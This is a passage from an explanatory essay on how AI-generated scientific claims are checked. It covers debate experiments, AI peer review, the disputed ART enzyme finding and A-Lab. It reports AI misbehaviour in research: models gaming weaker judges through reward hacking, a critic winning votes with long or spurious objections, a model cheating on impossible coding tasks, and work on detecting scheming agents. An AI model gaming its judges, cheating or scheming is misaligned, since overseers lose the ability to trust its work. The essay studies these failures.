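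The K2-18 b case supports much of this reply. An ideal debate in 2019 could have raised everything that Bézard's team noticed a year later, and might have prevented a confident announcement of water. But no argument could have established that the gas was methane, because nobody had yet recorded the planet's spectrum at enough of the wavelengths that distinguish methane from water.

Rewarding systems for admitting ignorance also requires a balance. If a system can always win by arguing that nobody can be sure, debate is useless, but developers would notice because so many debates would end that way. Irving and colleagues point out that developers might not notice the opposite failure, in which a system should admit ignorance but its opponent can't prove that it should. In the phosphine case, the opponent would have to name an explanation that the evidence leaves open. If neither system has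 thought of the true explanation, the debate can end in a confident wrong verdict even though both were honest.

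## Experiments on judging answers the judge cannot verify

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. In most experiments since then, researchers choose questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, either because a document is hidden from the judge or because the judge is a layperson or a weaker model. The researchers then count how often the judge is right with and without help. Many experiments also test *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent probably helps.

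Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe mixed early results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a long text did not make people more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could draw on a text hidden from the judge, and in 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker models in the same situation. But also in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton found that when the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this to mean that some of the earlier gains came from debaters passing on evidence the judge lacked. Debaters cannot do that for a claim like phosphine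 on Venus, because nobody has the missing evidence.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

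People who read a debate chose the right answer 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards, while accuracy among those who had a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made them doubt their answers and guess again, they would still have made about half of the improvement. Of the 92 people in this group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. They also finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that chance would produce about one time in four.

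The judges' confidence was more informative. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of the whole pool. The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

The team also used models as judges. The table shows how a selection of them did when they started from whatever they already believed.

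| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and the drop for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so debate had few errors to correct. To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that sticks to the false belief may be following its instructions, so the contrast with people is less clear than the paper's title suggests.

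An experiment with panels of seven models is relevant to correlated errors. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but did not help the panels of copies.

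### Debate as a source of reward

Developers train a model by rewarding good answers. If they have no answer key, another model can act as the judge, but approving wrong answers trains the model to produce more of them. Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate makes the judge's verdicts more accurate, but did not train any model on the results. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

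Judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. Judges scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models (7 points for one pair with a simpler prompt), and debate made no difference for the other two. In one of the three pairs where debate helped, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have approved.

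Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. A single criticism worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals, so the experiment supports having a critic more than it supports debate as Irving and colleagues designed it.

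Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and its reward was the share of eight votes it won from a weaker judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes the solver lost. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to the correct answers.

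Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With one, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak, 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near it for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Developers without an answer key could not see when accuracy peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

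The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this sort of hacking by default. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 raised accuracy, but its critic also learned to win with spurious objections. A limit of 150 words may be enough to point out a mistake in a competition problem, but it would leave little room to explain which of ALMA's dishes to leave out and why.

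A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, summarised by Elasky and colleagues, examined how well overseers can oversee stronger systems in four games: Mafia (a party game about finding hidden traitors), debate, a game about backdoors in code, and a war game. It compared the two sides using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. For a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Because the games are different tasks, debate's higher success rate doesn't mean that it would beat another method at the same task.

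### Judging research proposals

Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the value of a research proposal is partly a matter of opinion, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' opinions as the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence.

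Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the lowest agreed about 41% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually agree 40% to 60% of the time, so only Fable 5 did detectably better than chance, and only narrowly. Its agreement depended on how much it reasoned, falling to 48% at a low effort setting.

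Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Some models did better after seeing examples of the researchers' preferences, but their explanations often relied on crude rules about, for example, which techniques a particular researcher liked.

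The human score of 77% should also be read with caution, because Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. People outperform models on the pairs that at least one researcher found clear, but nobody has shown that they do so on the rest. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each, before an hour of discussion.

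Some research choices can be scored by experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing models and human experts each needed to reach a given result on a fixed AI research problem by designing a series of experiments. The efficiency of leading models relative to the best human attempts has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Because the experiments returned results along the way, a model could learn from its bad choices, which a judge comparing two proposals on paper can't do.

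Other researchers have used publication records in place of opinion. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, graded research pitches in management by journals' publication decisions and found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging them. Models they trained on such decisions did better. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares what researchers published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from a 2025 snapshot of the literature. The models addressed the same problems as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

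A model with better judgment than its field would score poorly on any of these tests. *IdeaTaste* examined this possibility by having experts rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and the ideas that no human paper shared received the lowest ratings. This is some evidence that those ideas were not good ones the field had overlooked, though the experts were still predicting which ideas would succeed. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) avoids the problem by treating a model's disagreement with a paper's authors as a preference, not an error. It can therefore describe what models prefer, such as scaling up a method, but not whether those preferences are right.

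### Forecasting results

Some predictions can be checked later, once the outcome is known. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances dated from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the technical approach behind an advance from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But no model exceeded 53% when predicting whether an advance would happen by a certain date, below the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored.

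In one example, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether research would show that a certain kind of opioid-like drug strengthens pain relief in mice without increasing side effects. It said no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely, but the finding did appear within the specified time. It then said yes to a false, altered version of the claim.

These scores may measure forecasting less well than they seem to. GPT-5.4 did about equally badly on advances from before its training data ended, some of which it could have read about. Either it had not retained them or the questions were hard even with hindsight. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. The difference between the two kinds of question still matters for vetting, because a model can give a convincing account of how something might work, such as a proposed way of making phosphine on Venus, without knowing whether it is true.

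### Finding errors in manuscripts

A narrower task for an AI reviewer is to find an error that is known to exist. The SPOT benchmark, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors acknowledged or that led to a retraction. The best system in the original test found 21.1% of them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (June 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a subset of SPOT. The two results are not directly comparable, because that subset contained only faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science, while much of the full benchmark concerns other kinds of errors, such as duplicated figures.

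A system that flagged every sentence would miss no errors, so a test of error-finding also has to count false alarms. Suppose each paper has one real error, and a reviewer flags ten passages per paper and catches the error half the time. An editor would then read 19 false alarms for every real error caught. SPOT can't measure false alarms properly. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that SPOT counts any criticism that matches no listed error as false, and that at least one such criticism turned out to be correct.

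Planted errors are easier to produce in quantity, and researchers now often have models write them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), several AI systems looked for 100 planted errors. Seven of the errors were not found by any system, and all the systems had trouble noticing omissions. Omissions are the most important kind of error in a claim reached by ruling out alternatives, because the list of alternatives may be missing an explanation. The test did not measure false alarms.

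The planted errors are not always real errors. For a pilot of AI reviewing at the AAAI conference, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), two people inspected 35 planted errors written by a model. They agreed that 22 were valid and worth raising in a review, and that nine were too minor to mention. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that models may plant mistakes that other models easily notice. In the tests of human reviewers, medical editors planted the errors by hand, so a model's score on model-written errors can't be compared with the quarter to a third that human reviewers caught.

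REPRO-Bench tests whether AI systems can assess the reproducibility of social-science papers from the accompanying data and code. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) cites weak results from this kind of test and from SPOT as evidence that AI has made papers easy to write without making them comparably easy to check. The newer SPOT scores weaken this evidence somewhat. Ma also argues that better models won't be enough, since one system can produce many plausible papers quickly while a reviewer has to reconstruct each argument from its prose. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions so that a reviewer can check one link at a time.

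### Ranking models without trusted answers

The usual benchmarks will stop working if models begin to answer questions that no person can mark. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to rank models without an answer key. One model writes a question and its own answer, and the other models try to find a fault in either. If none succeeds, the question goes to the models being ranked, and the model that wrote it tries to find faults in their answers.

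To claim that an answer is wrong, a critic has to point to something a judge can check from a short excerpt, such as a counterexample, a failed test or a faulty line of algebra. It can also object that the question is ambiguous or that the answer skips a step a reader would need. A panel of models rules on each objection, and people settle split decisions. An answer counts as correct if no objection is upheld.

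The researchers then estimate a strength $\beta$ for each model and a difficulty $\theta$ for each question from the wins and losses. The probability that a model gives an answer that survives is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta-\theta)}}.$$

A model survives half the time when its strength equals the question's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its strength is greater by 1. Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The ranking of the models was stable, correlated well with conventional benchmarks, and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges.

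Marro and colleagues state that a confirmed objection proves an answer wrong, but that an answer without one has only survived the critics who examined it. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will count their common mistake as correct, and the ranking will not reveal it. The method also works only in subjects where wrong answers contain mistakes a critic can point to.

### From known answers to unknown ones

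Nearly every score in these experiments depends on an answer that somebody already had or could later obtain. Even Marro and colleagues support their method by comparing its ranking with benchmarks that have answer keys. It is therefore an extrapolation to conclude that any of these methods would help a judge with a claim that nobody can check.

Kenton and colleagues defend testing on mathematics by arguing that they could not detect reward hacking without known answers. They kept those answers out of training, as if the task had none, and note that developers with an answer key would use it instead of a fallible judge. A related argument supports experiments with lay judges. If laypeople with AI help can match experts, experts with the same help might be able to judge work beyond their own ability.

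This is a good reason to run the experiments, and a method that fails on mathematics probably deserves little trust elsewhere. But the known answers can influence the outcome even if the training doesn't use them. Kenton and colleagues could confirm that their word limits worked by comparing the judge's verdicts with the truth. A team training a model to interpret spectra of distant planets would have to choose settings like these word limits without that comparison.

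The questions are also a biased sample, because researchers can only use those that somebody has managed to answer. In mathematics and programming, a wrong answer usually contains a mistake that a capable critic can find, but the early case for water on K2-18 b had no obviously faulty step. Elasky and colleagues describe the transfer of their result to subjects without automatic checks as a hypothesis, and transfer to science generally is also a hypothesis.

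A closer test would give debaters and a judge only the evidence that scientists had before a dispute was settled, and score the verdict against what later observations showed. The debaters would have to be models trained on data that did not include the outcome, which rules out current models for K2-18 b. Researchers could use disputes settled after a model's training ended, but there are few of those, and the test would still not cover disputes that no observation has settled.

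## The record of AI systems that make scientific claims

AI systems already publish scientific findings outside such tests, and other scientists have examined some of these findings closely. In the most prominent case of 2026, scientists have disputed what the system found, whether the finding was new and who deserves the credit.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The agents had been looking for systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The company's scientists gave the agents one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed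 it. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, without human input. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

One of those reports began as a digression. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme when it noted a repeating pattern it could see "by eye". It counted the copies, looked for similar arrays in known systems and published papers, and wrote up its findings. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long. Their preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, attributes the find to signals inside the model that respond to repeated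 DNA.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) calls the repeat pattern "reminiscent of CRISPR", the basis of today's gene editing. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as odd repeats in bacterial DNA. A CRISPR array stores short guides that determine which stretch of DNA the system cuts. ART has a similar layout but lacks the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays.

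Anthropic's scientists found that the phage copies the repeats into several separate short RNAs, which can be abundant. Data that were already public show that a quarter of an hour after one *Staphylococcus* phage infected its host, they accounted for up to 8% of all the RNA from the phage. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic notes that the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to run more experiments, but it is an argument from analogy. When Anthropic updated its page on October 28, it still described the function as unknown, and a search in early December found no later laboratory results.

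### Truth, novelty and credit

The announcement contained several claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences |
| The phage copies the repeats into short RNAs | Laboratory tests and published data |
| The enzyme uses those RNAs | Only that the two occur together |
| The system can edit genes | None |
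| Nobody had described it before | A literature search |
| Claude found it with only high-level direction | The team's account and the agents' transcripts |

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. A 200-letter stretch of DNA repeated several times in a row can't be a chance fluctuation, as a faint dip in a spectrum can. However, mistakes in copying DNA often produce repeats, so they may have no function.

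The biologist Lucas Harrington made the main objection in a post that the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The same article defended the search as legitimate scientific work and considered it notable that a general-purpose chatbot had narrowed 200,000 candidates to a few.

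According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called the result a "Claude-led discovery" and suggested that the molecular machine might offer a new method of gene editing. The evidence supports the DNA pattern but not yet the machine. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota pointed out that the results neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain the mechanism.

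The dispute over novelty began a few days after the announcement. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that unpublished work there had already described the same pattern. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) mentions researchers who say they have studied these structures since 2022. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two bodies of work. Even if Mestre is right, the agent may have searched the literature properly, since no search of published papers would turn up a draft dissertation. In that case, Anthropic could still be the first to have published the pattern, although others found it earlier.

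Credit is more awkward. Mestre had kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from them. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and admits having no proof of it, but thinks it more likely that people guided the search to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic maintains that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work.

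These disputes also affect one another. If two groups of specialists independently singled out the same pattern, Anthropic's claim to novelty is weaker, but the pattern is more likely to matter. If the agents had drawn on the Copenhagen work, the agreement would not be evidence that the pattern matters. Dated drafts could establish who was first, and the full prompts and transcripts could show how much people directed the search, but neither would show what the enzyme does.

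Some AI claims in biology are easier to test. When Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A laboratory can check whether a designed protein binds to its target, whereas the report on ART left open what its system was supposed to do.

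### A-Lab and the new materials

A claim tested by physical experiment can still be wrong if software misreads the result. In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted, in 17 days. Computer models had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how each product scattered X-rays. Software compared the scattering patterns with those expected for the target compound and likely by-products. If too little of the target had formed, A-Lab tried another recipe.

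In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined each product and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the measured X-ray patterns fit the expected ones poorly enough for a trained chemist to reject the match. Another mistake was to neglect *disorder*. The models had predicted crystals in which each element occupies its own positions. In real crystals, two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists have known for decades. The ordered and disordered versions scatter X-rays almost identically, but the ordered one should produce some extra peaks, which are often faint. The critics estimated that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds.

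The measurements and the powders were real, but the list of possible explanations was incomplete. The software searched for an ordered crystal and found a good enough match, much as the analyses of K2-18 b found water when methane explained the bump almost as well. In this case, chemists already knew the omitted explanation well and could check the team's published data for the absent peaks.

Ceder replied that a person could analyse the samples more carefully than A-Lab had, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This reply defends the laboratory's automation better than its claim to have made new materials. The A-Lab paper has since been corrected, and Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, cites press coverage of the episode as an example of how much work it takes to review such results. Li proposes that every AI-generated claim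 should be accompanied by a statement of the stronger claim that its evidence does not support. For a robotic laboratory, a successful run supports the claim that it made its targets by a stated criterion, but not the claim that the products are new. A-Lab's critics disputed both claims.

### Statements that experts scored

A single disputed case is not enough to estimate an error rate. Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI research systems, tried to measure one when it released Kosmos in November 2025. Given a dataset and a question, Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. It then writes a report that cites either a piece of code or a paper for each statement.

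Independent scientists judged 102 statements from three of these reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. They accepted 85.5% of statements about the data and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The difference still makes sense, because a scientist can rerun the code behind a statement about the data and read the paper behind one about the literature, while an interpretation may go beyond both.

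If a conclusion depends on five such statements and their errors are independent, all five will be true about 32% of the time.

The company chose the three reports and arranged the scoring, so these figures don't show how well Kosmos does on other questions. They are also a year old. But scoring statements separately is more informative than judging a whole report, because it shows which parts a reader should check first.

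In early 2025 Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also labeled some well-known ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a standard technique for training a model on small pieces of the data at a time.

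Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for borrowed work in 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24% paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one, and the original researchers confirmed the matches. Plagiarism detection software was poor at finding these cases because the wording was new. Like the disputes over ART and A-Lab, these cases are about novelty, and a paraphrased method might still work well. The models behind these systems are much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. The finding about plagiarism software should hold for longer, because better models are also better at rewording.

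### Planets that a neural network validated

Astronomers have relied on AI for some claims for years. NASA's Kepler telescope recorded thousands of stars that dimmed at regular intervals. A planet could cause the dimming, but so could a pair of stars eclipsing each other or a fault in the instrument. In 2021 Hamed Valizadegan of NASA's Ames Research Center and colleagues used a neural network called ExoMiner to validate 301 planets from the Kepler data. A planet counts as *validated* when the estimated combined probability of all other explanations is below 1%, even if no telescope has detected the planet in another way.

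The team measured ExoMiner's accuracy on signals that astronomers had already classified. With its threshold set so that 99% of the signals it accepted were planets, ExoMiner found 93.6% of the planets in the test set, compared with 76.3% for the best earlier classifier. This is a much better record than any AI system has for identifying gases in a planet's air, because the Kepler catalogue supplies thousands of labelled examples. But if the astronomers who assigned those labels had misclassified some type of eclipsing star as a planet, ExoMiner could have learned the mistake and scored well for repeating it.

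Validation can fail even without a neural network. In 2022 Prajwal Niraula of MIT and colleagues showed that three objects on the list of validated Kepler planets were small stars. An automated statistical method had accepted them, but newer measurements from the Gaia satellite showed that their host stars were larger than astronomers had thought, which meant the objects were too large to be planets. Any classifier that used the old sizes would have had the same problem. At a 1% error rate, about three of ExoMiner's 301 planets should also be something else, and most of the 301 orbit stars too faint for the usual follow-up, which measures how much a planet's gravity tugs on its star.

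AI agents can also be used to test astronomers' claims. ReplicationBench, released in October 2025, asks agents to reproduce results from published astrophysics papers, whose authors helped write the tasks. The best model at the time scored below 20%, but several generations of stronger models have since appeared. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can repeat an analysis, including any error in it. For example, an agent that exactly reproduced the 2019 analyses of K2-18 b would have repeated their mistaken detection of water.

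### An audit of 24 systems

Outsiders could challenge A-Lab's claims because its team had published the X-ray data. To find out how much other teams disclose, Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works and read 26 in full, 24 of which described a system that can be run. They recorded what each team had released and what checks it had reported.

| Disclosure | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
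| Code | 83% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 38% |

Code alone is often not enough to reproduce a result. An AI agent makes random choices as it works, so running the same program twice can lead to different experiments. A *seed* fixes the random choices, and a *trace* records what the agent did. With neither, a reviewer who gets a different answer can't tell whether the original was wrong or the agent made different choices.

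The audit also covered *closed loops*, in which a system uses each result to choose its next experiment. Nine of the systems had one. In seven, the loop was a mechanical re-run, and in another, the developers claimed that it validated results but reported no outside check. Only CAMEO, a 2020 system that chose which material samples to measure next, tested its conclusions against an external measurement inside the loop. It predates agents based on language models.

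Some older machines left better records than agents that reason in ordinary language. King (2026), who led the project that built a robot called Adam, writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that in 2009 it became the first machine to make scientific discoveries by running its own experiments. Adam studied yeast genes and expressed its background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic. Ding and colleagues point out that this line of robots logged each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form, so anyone could trace a claim back to its evidence. Agents that reason in ordinary language don't keep such a log automatically, and checking their own work can't replace it. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones.

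Ding and colleagues caution that the 38% for novelty is less certain than the 83%, because a second coder of the same papers agreed with the first less often about novelty checks and autonomy than about released code. They note that the survey mostly covers AI systems that do AI research, with five of the 24 drawn from other fields as a contrast. With so few systems, recoding one moves a percentage by about four points. The figures also count what developers reported, so a team may have checked novelty without saying so, or may have reported a check that it did badly.

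### Errors that nobody has found

Records like these can prove that certain failures happen. A-Lab, for example, showed that a robot's measurements can still be misinterpreted. These records can't show how often AI claims are wrong, because an error enters the record only after somebody looks for it and recognises it.

Suppose AI systems make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. Specialists closely examine 50 typical claims, which contain ten errors, and catch six of them. Dividing those six errors by all 1,000 claims would give an estimated error rate of 0.6%, when the true rate is 20%. The claims specialists choose to examine also aren't typical. Mestre spoke up because Anthropic's announcement was news around the world, and the same mistake in a minor paper might go unnoticed.

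Selection by developers distorts the record in the other direction. The public debate about ART concerns one of the 19 reports the agents filed, and nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how the other 18 turned out. Developers also tend to choose problems whose answers are easy to recognise. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to produce and to verify. This is an exception to Leike's principle that checking work is easier than doing it. Jiao's team therefore had GPT-5 design experiments with a jellyfish protein that glows green, so that a laboratory could quickly see whether they had worked. The choice was sensible, but success with a glowing protein is weak evidence about claims that have no such signal.

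Reviewers can estimate some of the errors they have missed. Suppose two people separately check the same set of AI reports. One finds 10 errors, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second person found 4 of the first person's 10, which suggests a detection rate of about 40%, so the reports probably contain about

$$\frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

errors. Together the two have found 14, which leaves about six. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and if both overlook the same difficult errors, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. An error that neither could recognise, such as an interpretation that fails because of an unconceived alternative, doesn't enter the calculation at all.

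## How an AI's claim differs from a scientist's

Science corrects many of its errors because rival groups make different mistakes and look for each other's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this protection will weaken when AI agents do the research.

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, write about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers estimate the probability that the next generation is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Releasing the new agents to check that estimate would be unsafe, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests.

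Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI research agents to be harder to find than human errors, even if the agents are not scheming. Training agents for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, AI mistakes look unlike human ones, and some AI arguments may be too hard for people to follow. Agents also tend to make the same mistakes as each other because they share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The evidence is stronger for some of these four claims than for others.

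### Training for approval

A model gets less reward when reviewers notice an error, so training tends to remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80 and miss 20. If training removes 72 of the 80, 28 errors remain. Reviewers then miss 71% of the errors instead of 20%, but the number they miss is still 20. Training does harm only if it also produces new errors that reviewers miss, for instance by teaching a model to disguise a gap in an argument.

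*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback made users more satisfied with a model's answers but also made unverified claims, weasel words and misleading half-truths more common. The feedback can also be poor. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. When half the feedback was corrupted, choosing answers by predicted reward worked no better than choosing at random, although the reward score kept rising.

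Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. But the testers caught that cheating, so it is not an example of an error that reviewers miss. People also write to please reviewers, and none of these studies compared how many errors reviewers miss in research by people and in research by AI agents, so that part of the argument is still an inference.

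### Unfamiliar mistakes

An AI agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could read the name. Bowkis and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake that human researchers are unlikely to make and reviewers might therefore not look for.

Evidence is mixed on how much AI mistakes differ from human ones. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared wrong answers by people and two AI models on puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. They looked for short programs that reproduced each wrong answer and found them for about half the answers in both groups. People and models both tended to choose rules that were too simple or that fit only some of the examples. Classifiers could not reliably distinguish human errors from those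 of models that outperformed people.

But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the correlation between model configurations was 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of effort. A reviewer might therefore recognise the kind of mistake a model makes but not expect it on the problem where it occurs.

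Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) collected more extreme cases in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the test shows that strange failures exist but not how common they are. A strange mistake can also be easy to spot. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a polished AI argument that asserts that all odd numbers are prime.

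### Arguments that people cannot follow

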